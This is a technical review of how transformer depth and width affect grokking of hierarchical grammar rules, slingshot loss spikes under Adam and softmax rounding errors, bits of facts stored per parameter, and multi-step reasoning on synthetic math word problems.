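In these experiments, depth has its clearest effect on language tasks. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) trained small transformers on sentences whose grammar fits two rules. In one task, the transformer turns a statement into a question, such as "The dog can swim" into "Can the dog swim?" It could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause.

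The two rules give different questions for sentences such as "The dog that has barked can swim". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Has the dog that barked can swim?", which is wrong, while the rule based on the sentence's structure correctly gives "Can the dog that has barked swim?" The training set contained only sentences where the rules agree, and the generalisation test contained sentences where they differ. A second task, changing the tense of verbs, involved a similar choice between rules.

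The transformers had 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 layers and a width of 512. Murty and colleagues trained ten seeds at each depth for 300,000 steps and counted how many eventually scored above 80% on the generalisation test. On both tasks, most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, while the shallowest and deepest networks rarely or never did.

Improvement often came long after accuracy on ordinary unseen sentences had levelled off. At that point, the average score at the best depth was below 40% on questions and below 50% on tense. By the end of training, the averages had risen to nearly 90% and nearly 80%. Murty and colleagues suggest that earlier studies, which had concluded that transformers can't learn such rules, stopped training too early and used networks that were too shallow (one to three layers) or too deep (twelve).

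This is evidence that depth helps up to a point, but the deeper networks were also larger. With standard layers, the 2-layer transformer has about 6 million parameters outside its embeddings and the 10-layer one has about 31 million. Size could therefore explain part of the improvement from two layers to the best depth. A shortage of parameters can't explain the later decline, but the deepest networks may have needed more than 300,000 steps. An experiment with matched parameter counts could compare six layers at width 512 with ten at a width of about 400, and train both for longer.

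The failed networks did well on unseen sentences of the familiar kind, which they could not have done by memorising whole training sentences alone. They had learned something general that worked wherever the two rules agree, but it was not the rule based on sentence structure. Depth may therefore affect which of two general rules a network learns, a possibility that the contrast between rules and memorising leaves out.

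Murty and colleagues found that the depths that generalised best were also those at which the networks' internal computation was most tree-like, combining words into phrases and phrases into larger ones. Neither the size of the weights nor how sharply attention focused on a few words predicted which depths would succeed. The trees that best matched the failed networks' computations were still close to the correct grammar, so those networks had learned much of the sentence structure but did not rely on it enough to answer correctly.

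## Slingshots and their relation to depth

In the LessWrong thread, Chan thought that having more layers was probably related to slingshots. This matters for memorising and generalising only if slingshots also help networks find rules. If both claims are true, depth could help networks find rules through a quirk of the optimiser, regardless of the architecture's own bias. The evidence for both claims is weaker than it first appears, partly because recent experiments trace many slingshots to rounding errors.

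### One turn of the cycle

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on division modulo 97, where *a* ÷ *b* is the number that gives *a* when multiplied by *b*. For example, 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. Their main network had two layers, a width of 128 and about 450,000 parameters. They used no weight decay and the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient.

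The network fitted the training pairs by about step 300, but its test accuracy started to improve only after step 100,000. During the long wait it went through a repeating cycle:

1. The network classifies every training pair correctly, and the loss is very low.
2. The last layer's weights grow quickly. The features from the layers below barely change.
3. The curvature of the loss rises sharply, meaning that its slope changes faster as the weights move. The loss spikes, and the network gets some training pairs wrong again.
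4. The features change rapidly and the last layer's weights stop growing. Test accuracy often jumps at this point.
5. The network fits the training pairs again, and growth resumes.

The growth in the second step is expected. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, falls as the network puts more probability on the right answer but never reaches zero. Larger weights in the last layer make the network more confident, so they keep lowering the loss.

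Thilak and colleagues found the slingshot cycle on all 18 of the algorithmic datasets they tried, and on photographs. It appeared with Adam and two related optimisers, AdamW and RMSProp, but never with plain gradient descent. A transformer trained for 1.5 million steps by gradient descent with momentum had no slingshots and didn't generalise at any of the three learning rates tried.

### What Adam's small constant does

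Adam keeps a running average *m* of each weight's gradient and another, *v*, of its square. With learning rate μ, it changes the weight by

$$-\mu\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}.$$

The constant ε prevents division by zero and is normally 10⁻⁸. If a gradient stays steady, the step is close to μ unless the gradient is around the size of ε or smaller.

When Thilak and colleagues raised ε, the networks had fewer slingshots and grokked later. At 10⁻⁵, the slingshots vanished and the network hadn't generalised after 500,000 steps. Across the ε values they tried on division, only the networks with slingshots grokked.

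They illustrate why ε might matter with a quadratic loss. In one dimension, let the loss be ½*ax*², where *a* is the curvature, and leave out Adam's running averages. Each step then changes *x* to

$$x\left(1-\frac{\mu a}{a|x|+\varepsilon}\right).$$

Close to the minimum, *a*|*x*| is negligible beside ε, so each step multiplies *x* by about 1 − μ*a*/ε. This factor lies between −1 and 1, and *x* shrinks towards zero, only if

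$$a<\frac{2\varepsilon}{\mu}.$$

At the experiment's learning rate (μ) of 0.001, Adam is stable only if the curvature stays below 0.00002 when ε is 10⁻⁸, or below 0.02 when ε is 10⁻⁵. The limit for plain gradient descent is 2/μ, or 2,000. Thilak and colleagues suggest that training with a small ε drifts into a region too curved for Adam, which then abruptly moves the weights elsewhere.

The quadratic makes it plausible that a small ε leaves late training fragile, but it doesn't produce a slingshot. If the curvature exceeds the limit, *x* eventually bounces between two points, each slightly less than μ/2 from the minimum. With a curvature of 1 and ε at 10⁻⁸, the loss stays around 10⁻⁷ and neither builds up slowly nor spikes. The example also has a fixed curvature and a minimum at a finite weight, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling as the weights grow. Thilak and colleagues found that the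 curvature peaked near the loss spikes, but the spikes could have caused the rise in curvature. They offer their explanation as a hypothesis, and the journal version, *The Slingshot Effect* (2024), still calls for a revised theoretical analysis.

Raising ε also slows all late training, which makes the link to grokking harder to interpret. A weight with a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸ moves 0.0005 per step at the default ε but only about 0.000001 at an ε of 10⁻⁵, so 500,000 steps at the larger ε move it about as far as 1,000 at the default. The network may therefore have failed to generalise because it had almost stopped learning, whether or not slingshots would have helped.

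### Rounding errors in the loss

A different explanation starts with the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores for the possible answers into probabilities. Computers usually store these numbers in 32 bits, or about seven significant decimal digits.

Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one's score is 17 points higher. The wrong answer then has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. To find the right answer's probability, the computer divides 1 by 1 + 4 × 10⁻⁸, but in 32-bit arithmetic that sum rounds to 1. The right answer therefore gets a probability of exactly 1, and the gradient for its score is zero. This starts to happen at a lead of about 16 points.

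*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) calls this softmax collapse and found that it can stop a network from grokking. When the softmax was calculated in 64 bits, or replaced with a gentler function, both MLPs and transformers generalised without weight decay. One of the MLPs had only two hidden layers of 200 units.

*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao et al., 2026) argues that softmax collapse also causes slingshots. In the two-answer example, the exact gradients for the two scores are −4 × 10⁻⁸ and +4 × 10⁻⁸, which sum to zero. Rounding removes the first but leaves the second, so the sum is no longer zero. The last layer has a vector of weights for each answer, and this imbalance makes the average of these vectors drift away from the average feature vector. The drift pushes the features the opposite way, which makes the weights drift faster.

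Under simplifying assumptions about the features, Liu and colleagues show that both averages grow exponentially. With *K* equally common answers and a total probability *r* left on the wrong ones, each step of gradient descent multiplies them by

$$1+\frac{\mu r}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

Adam speeds this up enormously, because its effective learning rate can rise to μ/ε when the gradients are tiny. The table gives rough estimates of the doubling time for ten answers, with *r* = 10⁻⁷ and μ = 0.001, next to the curvature limits from the quadratic.

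| Optimiser | Curvature limit | Highest effective learning rate | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, ε = 10⁻⁸ | 0.00002 | 100,000 | 220 steps |
| Adam, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 0.02 | 100 | 220,000 steps |
| Gradient descent | 2,000 | 0.001 | 22 billion steps |

Both explanations predict that raising ε to 10⁻⁵ will suppress slingshots and that slingshots won't occur under plain gradient descent, so those results can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

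Changing the numerical precision can test whether curvature causes the spikes. When Liu and colleagues calculated only the loss in 64 bits and left the rest of the network in 32, the spikes disappeared, whereas an instability caused by curvature should have persisted. The spikes also disappeared when the researchers kept the 32-bit calculation but adjusted the gradients so that they cancelled, which tests the feedback loop more specifically.

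Another test switched from Adam to gradient descent once the training loss had reached zero, with a learning rate of 100,000. A spike occurred at about the same time as with Adam, but training never recovered. Adam therefore seems to contribute to the spike through the size of its steps.

The spike comes when the growing averages reduce the right answer's lead to below 16 points on some training examples, and the missing gradient returns for those examples. Liu and colleagues estimate that the gradient jumps from about 3 × 10⁻⁹ to at least 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, while Adam's running averages still reflect the quiet period. They calculate that the resulting step is about 0.0004, which matches the changes they measured in the last layer during a spike. With an ε of 10⁻⁵, the step would be about 0.0000015.

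The estimate explains the size of these steps better than it explains the jump. Before the spike, the measured steps averaged around 0.00001, but the same formula gives about 0.00023 for them.

Liu and colleagues also argue against the curvature explanation by proving that the curvature of cross-entropy goes to zero as the network becomes certain of the right answers. This argument is less convincing than the precision experiments because it compares the curvature with gradient descent's limit of 2/μ, whereas Adam's limit in the quadratic is a hundred million times lower. Curvature does seem to cause some instabilities. In a network with a hidden width of 20, 64-bit training removed the late spikes but not the oscillations early in training, when the curvature was still large.

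Loss spikes under Adam can also occur without rounding errors. Liu and colleagues describe work by Bai and colleagues in which a long period of small gradients lets Adam's running average *v* decay, making the effective learning rate too large for the curvature. Molybog and colleagues instead attribute spikes in large-scale training to gradients that become correlated over time. Anyone claiming that depth causes slingshots therefore has to specify which kind of spike they mean.

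### Grokking without slingshots

Slingshots aren't necessary for grokking. Even in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, transformers with weight decay reached high test accuracy quickly without a clear slingshot cycle. The main text describes this training as stable, but an appendix reports that the loss remained unstable.

Thilak and colleagues also fixed the lengths of the last layer's weight and feature vectors. With a well-chosen scale for the scores, the division network showed no instability and still grokked late in training. Nanda and colleagues found that many of their one-layer transformers grokked without slingshots when trained with weight decay. In 64-bit experiments, Prieto and colleagues found that networks can also grok without weight decay. That precision removed the spikes in Liu and colleagues' tests.

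These results fit together if slingshots mostly restart learning that rounding has stalled. In 32-bit precision without weight decay, softmax collapse stalls learning, and a slingshot restarts it by making the network misclassify some training examples. At higher precision, learning doesn't stall as early, so a restart is less necessary. This would explain why Thilak and colleagues saw grokking mainly alongside slingshots, without assuming that slingshots themselves favour learning rules.

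A slingshot may still move a network towards better solutions. The LessWrong post *the slingshot helps with learning* tested this on MLPs with one hidden layer of 128 units. The inputs were 40-bit strings, and the correct answer was the parity of three of the bits, which the network had to identify.

Over 100 training runs, the median change in the logarithm of test loss was −0.44 across a slingshot and −0.04 over equally long periods without one. When the weights were instead moved the same distance in random directions from the same starting points, the median change was −0.37. The difference between slingshots and random moves wasn't statistically significant, so most of the benefit may come from moving the weights far enough, regardless of direction.

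In *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a forum discussion between Kaarel and Dmitry, Dmitry's favourite explanation for grokking is the slingshot mechanism. In his experiments with Nina Rimsky on modular addition, Adam and large learning rates both made networks more likely to generalise. The Adam result fits his explanation, but the learning-rate result doesn't fit well, because Liu and colleagues later found that *smaller* learning rates made slingshots much more likely. The benefit of large learning rates probably has another cause.

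### Are slingshots more common in deeper networks?

Chan's attempts to produce slingshots are the most direct evidence that depth matters. He could produce them consistently in transformers with two or more layers, but not reliably in one-layer transformers and not at all in one-layer MLPs. He reported this informally, without run counts or a parameter-matched comparison. Nanda and colleagues, including Chan, likewise report significant slingshots in two-layer transformers and none in many one-layer ones.

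Thilak and colleagues tested networks of several depths, but they report no experiment that varies only depth on the same task. Their shallowest transformer had two layers, so their results can't show whether one layer would have been enough. The table lists the available reports in order of depth. The six-layer MLPs of Liu and colleagues have five hidden layers and an output layer.

| Layers | Network | Slingshots | Source |
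|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP | Never | Chan |
| 1 hidden | MLP with AdamW and weight decay | Yes, on a looser definition | *the slingshot helps with learning* |
| 1 | Transformer | Unreliable | Chan |
| 2 | Transformer | Yes | Chan; Thilak and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| 4 | MLP | Yes | Thilak and colleagues |
| 6 | MLP | Yes | Thilak and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| 6 | Linear network | Yes | Thilak and colleagues |
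| 11 | Convolutional network | Yes | Liu and colleagues |
| 12 | Vision transformer | Yes | Thilak and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| 18 | ResNet | No | Liu and colleagues |

Depth doesn't guarantee slingshots, since the 18-layer ResNet had none. On the same photographs, Liu and colleagues saw spikes in all 20 runs of their MLPs, vision transformers and 11-layer convolutional networks. They attribute the exception to how quickly the ResNet learned. The probability it gave to wrong answers kept falling rapidly, which kept the feedback loop from growing. If extra layers help a network fit its data this quickly, they could even prevent slingshots.

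Slingshots don't require a second layer. Nanda and colleagues induced them in a one-layer transformer by calculating the loss at lower precision, which is also good evidence that rounding errors cause slingshots.

The slingshots in one-hidden-layer MLPs are harder to classify. *the slingshot helps with learning* uses the term for any loss spike that comes with a sudden increase in the size of the weights, while Thilak and colleagues describe weights that grow before the spike and plateau after it. The post also describes a different mechanism. It is clearest for hinge loss, which is exactly zero once every training example is correct by a sufficient margin.

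With no gradient left, weight decay slowly shrinks the weights until an example loses its margin. Adam's running averages have decayed by then, so the returning gradient produces a step about three times the learning rate. The author found no slingshots without weight decay, or with Adam instead of AdamW, although Thilak and colleagues saw them under those conditions.

There may therefore be at least two kinds of slingshot, one that needs weight decay and one that weight decay suppresses. The first kind could explain why Nanda and colleagues saw slingshots in two-layer transformers trained with weight decay, and why training with weight decay is still unstable in Thilak and colleagues' appendix. If so, Chan could have observed either kind.

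The grokking experiments that varied depth provide little evidence about how depth relates to slingshots. Manir and Rupa infer slingshots from a seed that grokked late, without measuring the slingshot cycle, and Fan and colleagues report no plateaus in weight size in their MLPs.

If slingshots are more common in deeper networks, several conjectures could explain why. One is that the same percentage growth in every layer's weights raises a deep network's scores more than a shallow network's, so a deep network could reach the 16-point lead after less growth in each layer.

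Another possibility is that the feedback loop needs several layers below the last one to move the features freely. Liu and colleagues assume in their proof that the features can move freely, and warn that this may not hold in shallow networks. With a single layer of weights, the features are the inputs themselves, which training can't change, so the loop cannot form.

The difference could also come from size, since a second layer of the same width adds parameters. Liu and colleagues say that a network needs enough capacity to reduce its loss to the rounding threshold, and extra width could provide that capacity just as well as an extra layer.

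A small experiment could separate these possibilities. A one-layer transformer of width 181 has about as many non-embedding parameters as the two-layer, width-128 model that Thilak and colleagues used. Researchers could train each model twice without weight decay, once with the loss calculated in 32 bits and once in 64, and record the last layer's weights throughout. If only the two-layer network had slingshots in 32 bits, extra parameters alone couldn't explain the difference. If neither had them in 64 bits, calculating the loss in 64 bits would be enough to remove slingshots from a comparison of how deep and shallow networks generalise.

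## How depth and width affect the facts a transformer can store

The capacity theorems favour deep, narrow networks, but their proofs set the weights by hand. Several research groups have instead trained transformers and measured how much they store. In these experiments, the total number of parameters matters far more than the split between depth and width.

### Measuring storage in bits

A fair measurement of storage needs data with no pattern, as in the theorems. If a computer picks each invented person's birthplace at random from 200 cities, a network can reliably output the right city only if it has stored it. A fact with *n* equally likely answers carries log₂ *n* bits of information, so each birthplace carries about 7.6 bits.

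Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers modelled on GPT-2 on short biographies of invented people. Each person's attributes, such as birth date, university and employer, contain about 47.6 bits of information. They counted only the bits in the names and attributes, not the surrounding wording. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, the maximum was about 1 bit per parameter.

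*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a network can store by training it on sequences of 64 random tokens. The tokens come from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each carries 11 bits. If a trained network gives the right token a probability of ½, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, and the researchers count the other 10 as stored. They trained each network on larger and larger datasets until the total number of stored bits stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

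The two figures measure different things. A network trained on biographies uses some of its parameters to model English sentences, which don't count towards its total, whereas every token of a random sequence does. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. However, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.78 bits per parameter when transformers memorised random labels. Capacity per parameter depends on the task and the training, so it makes sense to compare network shapes only within one experiment.

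### Similar sizes, different shapes

Allen-Zhu and Li found that transformers store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter "irrespective of depth or width". Their networks included one with 2 layers of width 1,280 and one with 16 layers of width 256, and some were both deeper and wider than others. Only one-layer transformers stored slightly less, especially when each fact appeared 100 times in training. This is good evidence that shape has little effect, but the study has few pairs of networks that differ in shape and are similar in size, because Allen-Zhu and Li left out shapes that were close in size to others.

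Morris and colleagues trained a grid of networks with 1 to 8 layers and widths of 32 to 256. The table pairs networks of similar total size, including embeddings, and shows the bits stored per parameter with 16-bit and 32-bit weights.

| Layers | Width | Parameters | 16-bit | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 185,000 | 3.74 | 3.92 |
| 8 | 32 | 169,000 | 2.86 | 3.02 |
| 1 | 128 | 469,000 | 3.61 | 3.65 |
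| 8 | 64 | 535,000 | 3.19 | 3.83 |
| 1 | 256 | 1.33 million | 2.88 | 3.12 |
| 4 | 128 | 1.06 million | 3.53 | 3.78 |
| 2 | 256 | 2.12 million | 3.66 | 4.01 |
| 8 | 128 | 1.86 million | 3.49 | 3.89 |

Neither shape is consistently better. The two weakest networks are the narrowest eight-layer one and the widest one-layer one, so extreme shapes may waste some capacity. But the networks in each pair differ by at most about a quarter, far less than the savings that depth brings in the theorems.

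Two other experiments varied width, but their wider networks also had more parameters, so the results don't separate the effect of width from that of size. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, Heinzerling and Inui (2020) kept the depth at 12 layers and measured how many facts from the Wikidata database a transformer could learn with 80% accuracy. A network of width 384 with 55 million parameters stored one million facts, and one of width 960 with 160 million parameters stored seven million. In *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers* (2023), an attention layer with four heads, or parallel lookups, memorised about 550 random labels, and one with eight heads memorised about 1,300.

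### The smallest network that remembers everything

*How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to break this pattern. For a given number of facts, they looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn them all. Its width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

Each fact had three parts, a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". The network received the subject and relation as two tokens and had to output the object. Each of the *n* entities was the subject of three facts, one for each of the three relations, so there were *N* = 3*n* facts in total. The object of each fact was a random choice from all *n* entities.

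A network succeeded if it gave the right object for every fact for 50 consecutive training steps. Every step used the entire dataset, because random batches caused loss spikes that made the necessary width look larger. Training could last 40,000 steps after a warm-up, which allowed up to 40,000 exposures to each fact, compared with 1,000 in Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiment.

An automated search also tuned the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay. It completed 60 trials for each of two types of schedule, with three random seeds per trial. For each setting, the researchers started at width 32, halved the width until training failed, then searched the widths between the last success and the first failure.

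| Facts | Entities | Smallest width (mean) | Share of parameters in embedding table | Bits per parameter, table included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | 3.33 | 25% | 0.72 |
| 360 | 120 | 6.67 | 56% | 1.71 |
| 3,120 | 1,040 | 12.67 | 86% | 2.04 |
| 12,480 | 4,160 | 16.00 | 95% | 2.15 |
| 49,920 | 16,640 | 19.00 | 99% | 2.18 |

The curve that fits best is

$$d = 2.756\ln(N+80.6)-10.09,$$

so for large datasets, doubling the number of facts adds about two units of width. Basareh and colleagues compared each curve's errors with the spread between seeds. This test rejected a straight line and a power law in which width grows as *N*^0.26.

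The case against the power law depends on the largest datasets, since the test did not reject it on datasets of up to 6,240 facts. The researchers repeated the experiment on OLMo-3, a newer transformer design, but only up to that size, and both curves were again acceptable.

The result also depends on tuning. When the hyperparameter search covered only the learning rate and batch size, the required width grew roughly as *N*^0.75, so poor tuning can look like a lack of capacity.

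### Facts in the embedding table

The embedding table, which has a row of *d* numbers for every entity, is a large part of the explanation. Adding facts in this experiment means adding entities, so the table grows even if the rest of the network stays the same. With 49,920 facts and a width of 19, the table has about 316,000 parameters and the rest of the network has 4,617.

Those 4,617 parameters can't hold the facts. Each object is one of 16,640 entities and takes about 14 bits, or roughly 700,000 bits for the whole dataset. Even at 32 bits each, the parameters hold fewer than 148,000 bits. The table must therefore hold most of the information, and the rest of the network mainly reads it.

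Basareh and colleagues mention a geometric reason to expect a logarithm, which is that the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. But simply counting bits also predicts one. Each entity is the subject of three facts, and each of those facts takes log₂ *n* bits. If nearly all the parameters are in the table and each stores about two bits, every row needs

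$$d\approx\frac{3\log_2 n}{2}$$

numbers. For 16,640 entities this gives a width of 21, close to the measured 19. The logarithmic growth is therefore compatible with the linear scaling in earlier studies. Basareh and colleagues themselves measured between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest datasets once they included the table.

Another experiment kept the number of facts at 9,216 and varied the number of entities. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the table had far fewer rows and the network needed a width of 45. Two bits per parameter would predict widths of about 6.5 and 42, so this rule roughly accounts for both results.

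This makes it risky to apply the logarithmic law to language models, which usually have a fixed vocabulary and spell out most names with several tokens. If the table stopped growing and the two-bit rule still held, a one-layer network's width would eventually have to grow roughly with the square root of the number of facts. Basareh and colleagues say they haven't tested how the required width grows when the table's size is fixed.

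### Sixteen layers of width 8

Basareh and colleagues measured the effect of depth by fixing the width at 8 and looking for the largest dataset that a network could learn perfectly. The last two columns of the table come from applying their parameter formulas, with the embedding table included, to their results.

| Layers | Facts stored (mean) | Range across seeds | Total parameters | Bits per parameter |
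|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 730 | 720–750 | 2,900 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1,580 | 990–2,010 | 6,000 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2,560 | 2,310–2,760 | 10,400 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 3,010 | 2,940–3,060 | 13,300 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 3,290 | 3,180–3,420 | 15,800 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 4,160 | 3,990–4,320 | 21,600 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 4,850 | 4,530–5,010 | 26,900 | 1.9 |

A transformer with 16 times as many layers stored 6.6 times as many facts. The fitted power law for the number of facts *N* given the number of layers *L* is *N* = 870*L*^0.652, so doubling the depth multiplies capacity by about 1.6. A logarithmic curve, in which each doubling adds about 920 facts, fits at least as well. The two curves are close over this range but diverge beyond it. At 64 layers, the power law predicts about 13,000 facts and the logarithmic curve about 6,200.

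Width had a much larger effect than depth. In a one-layer network, doubling the width from 7 to 14 raised the number of facts stored from 452 to 7,379, a factor of 16. However, the comparison also favours width because widening a network lengthens the rows of its embedding table, while adding layers does not.

It is fairer to compare how many parameters the networks use to store the same 4,850 facts. The 16-layer network of width 8 uses about 14,000 parameters outside its table. A one-layer network of width 14, which can store these facts with capacity left over, uses about 2,600. With the table included, the totals are about 27,000 and 25,000. In this setting, the wider network therefore uses less than a fifth as many parameters as the deeper one if the table is excluded, but only 6% fewer if it is included.

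The table also helps explain why capacity grew more slowly than depth. It makes up more than two-thirds of the one-layer network, so a network with sixteen times as many layers has only 9.4 times as many parameters. Each fact also takes more bits to store when there are more entities to choose from. Measured in bits, storage grew by a factor of 8.9, nearly as much as the total number of parameters.

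The bits stored per parameter fell from 2.4 at four layers to 1.9 at sixteen. Depth itself could have caused the drop, but so could the training budget, which was the same at every depth. One-layer runs typically finished about halfway through the budget, and deeper ones between 77% and 91% of the way through. Deeper networks were also less stable. The share of runs that reached perfect recall but could not hold it for 50 steps rose from 2.9% at one layer to 10.3% at eight. Longer training might therefore raise the bits stored per parameter in the deepest networks.

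A width of 8 is also extremely small, and Basareh and colleagues didn't vary width and depth together. Morris and colleagues partly fill this gap with a grid of widths and depths. At width 256, going from one layer to eight multiplied the bits stored by 6.5 and the number of parameters by 5.2. At width 8, the same change multiplied the bits by about 5.7 and the parameters by 5.5. In both cases, the bits stored grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

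### Why training falls short of the theorems

Under Yang and Yang's *W*²*L*² bound for feedforward networks, doubling the depth at a fixed width could quadruple capacity. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) proves a similar result for transformers. A transformer of width 14 and depth about √*N* can memorise a label for each of *N* sequences if the token vectors are reasonably far apart. It needs about √*N* parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no transformer can memorise every possible labelling with substantially fewer.

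The construction has a single attention layer, which is the only layer that combines tokens. A long stack of feedforward layers first turns each token into a number, and the attention layer averages these numbers to give each sequence an identifying code. A second long stack then converts the codes into labels, using the method of Vardi and colleagues. Nearly all the depth is therefore in layers that process each token separately.

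As in the feedforward theorems, the construction saves parameters by packing more bits into each one. For a million sequences with yes-or-no labels, it would use on the order of a thousand parameters with a thousand bits each, ignoring constants and logarithms. But trained networks use only a few bits of each weight. When Morris and colleagues raised the precision from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose by only 9% on average. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained weights to 8 bits with almost no loss.

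With a fixed number of usable bits per weight, doubling the number of layers can at most double what those layers hold, so capacity can't keep quadrupling. The trained networks behave as if the limit were about two to four bits per weight. The amount a network stores after gradient descent is only a lower bound on what it could store, so training might still find more efficient codes. But none of the experiments gives evidence that deeper transformers find the codes used in the theorems.

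Under the logarithmic width law, the parameters outside the embedding table grow only as (log *N*)². This is consistent with the lower bound of √*N* parameters because the table in those experiments is also trained and grows in proportion to the number of facts.

### Facts that follow a rule

The results on random facts cannot show that wide networks tend to memorise when another method would work, because memorising is the only way to answer correctly. Basareh and colleagues also tested two datasets in which some facts follow from others.

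In the first, every relation was symmetric. If Ann is Ben's sibling, then Ben is Ann's sibling, so half the facts follow from the other half. In the second, one relation combined the other two, so a third of the facts follow from the rest. For example, the mother of a person's parent is that person's grandmother.

With 360 or more facts, one-layer networks needed less width to learn either patterned dataset than to learn random facts. A network that stored every fact separately would not have benefited from the patterns, so this is evidence against the idea that shallow networks only memorise individual examples even when the data have structure. However, all of these networks were less than 20 units wide, so the result is weak evidence about wide networks.

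When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the saving disappeared and all three kinds of data required the same width. Training settings can therefore determine whether a network of a given depth benefits from a pattern in the data, much as they determined which networks grokked modular addition.

However, the tests measured only recall of the training facts. Nobody tested whether a network that had seen "Ann is Ben's sibling", but not the reverse, could infer that Ben is Ann's sibling, as it should be able to if it had learned the symmetry rule.

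The two-relation data are even harder to interpret. Two people with the same parent also have the same grandmother in this dataset, so a network could save space by giving them similar vectors, without looking up one fact and then another. The experiment also tested only one-layer networks on the structured data, so it can't show whether deeper networks would use the rules better.

Morris and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a network's shape determines whether it memorises or generalises. When they trained transformers on real text, the networks memorised individual passages until the dataset exceeded their capacity, then increasingly learned patterns that also helped on unseen text. Morris and colleagues call this change grokking, although it comes from adding data rather than training for longer. If capacity depends mostly on the total number of parameters, reshaping a network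 at a fixed size should barely change how much data it takes to exceed that capacity.

A network's capacity for facts is also a poor guide to how well it can reason with them. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) compared transformers with linear models, which replace standard attention with a running summary of fixed size. With comparable additions to both designs, the linear models stored about 40% more knowledge, but the transformers could follow chains of lookups two to four times as long.

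## How depth and width affect multi-step reasoning in transformers

The balance between depth and width has little effect on how many unrelated facts a transformer can store, but a large effect on how well it solves problems that require combining several pieces of information in turn. This fits the theorems on sequential computation. Studies disagree about how deep a network should be for ordinary language modelling, which mixes recall, grammar and a little reasoning.

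### Invented school mathematics

In another part of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye et al. (2024) trained transformers from scratch on computer-generated word problems. In a very small problem, a classroom might have 5 more chairs than desks, 3 times as many desks as tables, twice as many lamps as tables, and 4 tables. The task is to find the number of chairs. The network has to write out the solution (4 tables, 12 desks, 17 chairs) and leave out the lamps, because the training solutions contain only necessary steps.

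The real problems are much harder because they describe up to 28 quantities in random order, including some totals that the text never defines. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small. A problem's length is the number of arithmetic operations in its shortest solution. In the harder of two datasets, training problems had up to 21 operations and test problems had up to 32. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

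Memorising problems would not have helped the networks. The researchers generated new problems throughout training, solutions with 21 operations can follow at least 90 trillion patterns, and the test problems used patterns kept out of the training data. The experiment therefore compares how well networks of different shapes learn a general method.

The researchers trained five shapes at each of two sizes. The parameter counts below use the standard formula 12*Ld*². The fourth column covers hard problems with the question at the end, and the last gives the average over 26 tests of different lengths and formats.

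| Layers | Width | Parameters outside embeddings | Accuracy at 30 operations | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,344 | 87 million | 62.1% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 960 | 88 million | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| 12 | 768 | 85 million | 91.0% | 91.9% |
| 16 | 640 | 79 million | 94.2% | 92.5% |
| 20 | 576 | 80 million | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 1,920 | 177 million | 37.0% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 1,344 | 173 million | 88.6% | 91.3% |
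| 12 | 1,088 | 170 million | 93.5% | 92.1% |
| 16 | 960 | 177 million | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 832 | 166 million | 95.9% | 94.7% |

The 20-layer network of width 576 solved far more problems than the 4-layer network of width 1,920, which has more than twice as many parameters. The gap grew with problem length. At 21 operations, the longest in training, the deep network solved 99.8% of the problems and the shallow one 71.7%. These figures fell to 97.0% and 46.3% at 28 operations, and to 87.4% and 27.3% at 32.

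Most of the benefit came from the first few extra layers. At the smaller size, going from 4 layers to 8 raised average accuracy by 18 points, and going from 8 to 20 raised it by less than 4. At the larger size, 16 layers did slightly better than 20.

The 4-layer results also look partly like a training problem. The wider 4-layer network did worse than the narrower one, although it has twice the parameters and could represent everything the narrower one can. All the networks used the same learning rate, which may not have suited a width of 1,920. The researchers ran two seeds with two ways of generating answers and reported the best result for each test, so the table doesn't show how much the runs varied. Still, the narrower 4-layer network was also far behind, and the pattern from 8 layers upwards doesn't depend on the 4-layer networks.

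### Planning before the first step

Depth still matters when the network writes out its working, even though each written step gives it another pass through all its layers. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to planning. To write the shortest solution, the network has to know which quantities it needs before it starts computing them, and the training text never shows this planning.

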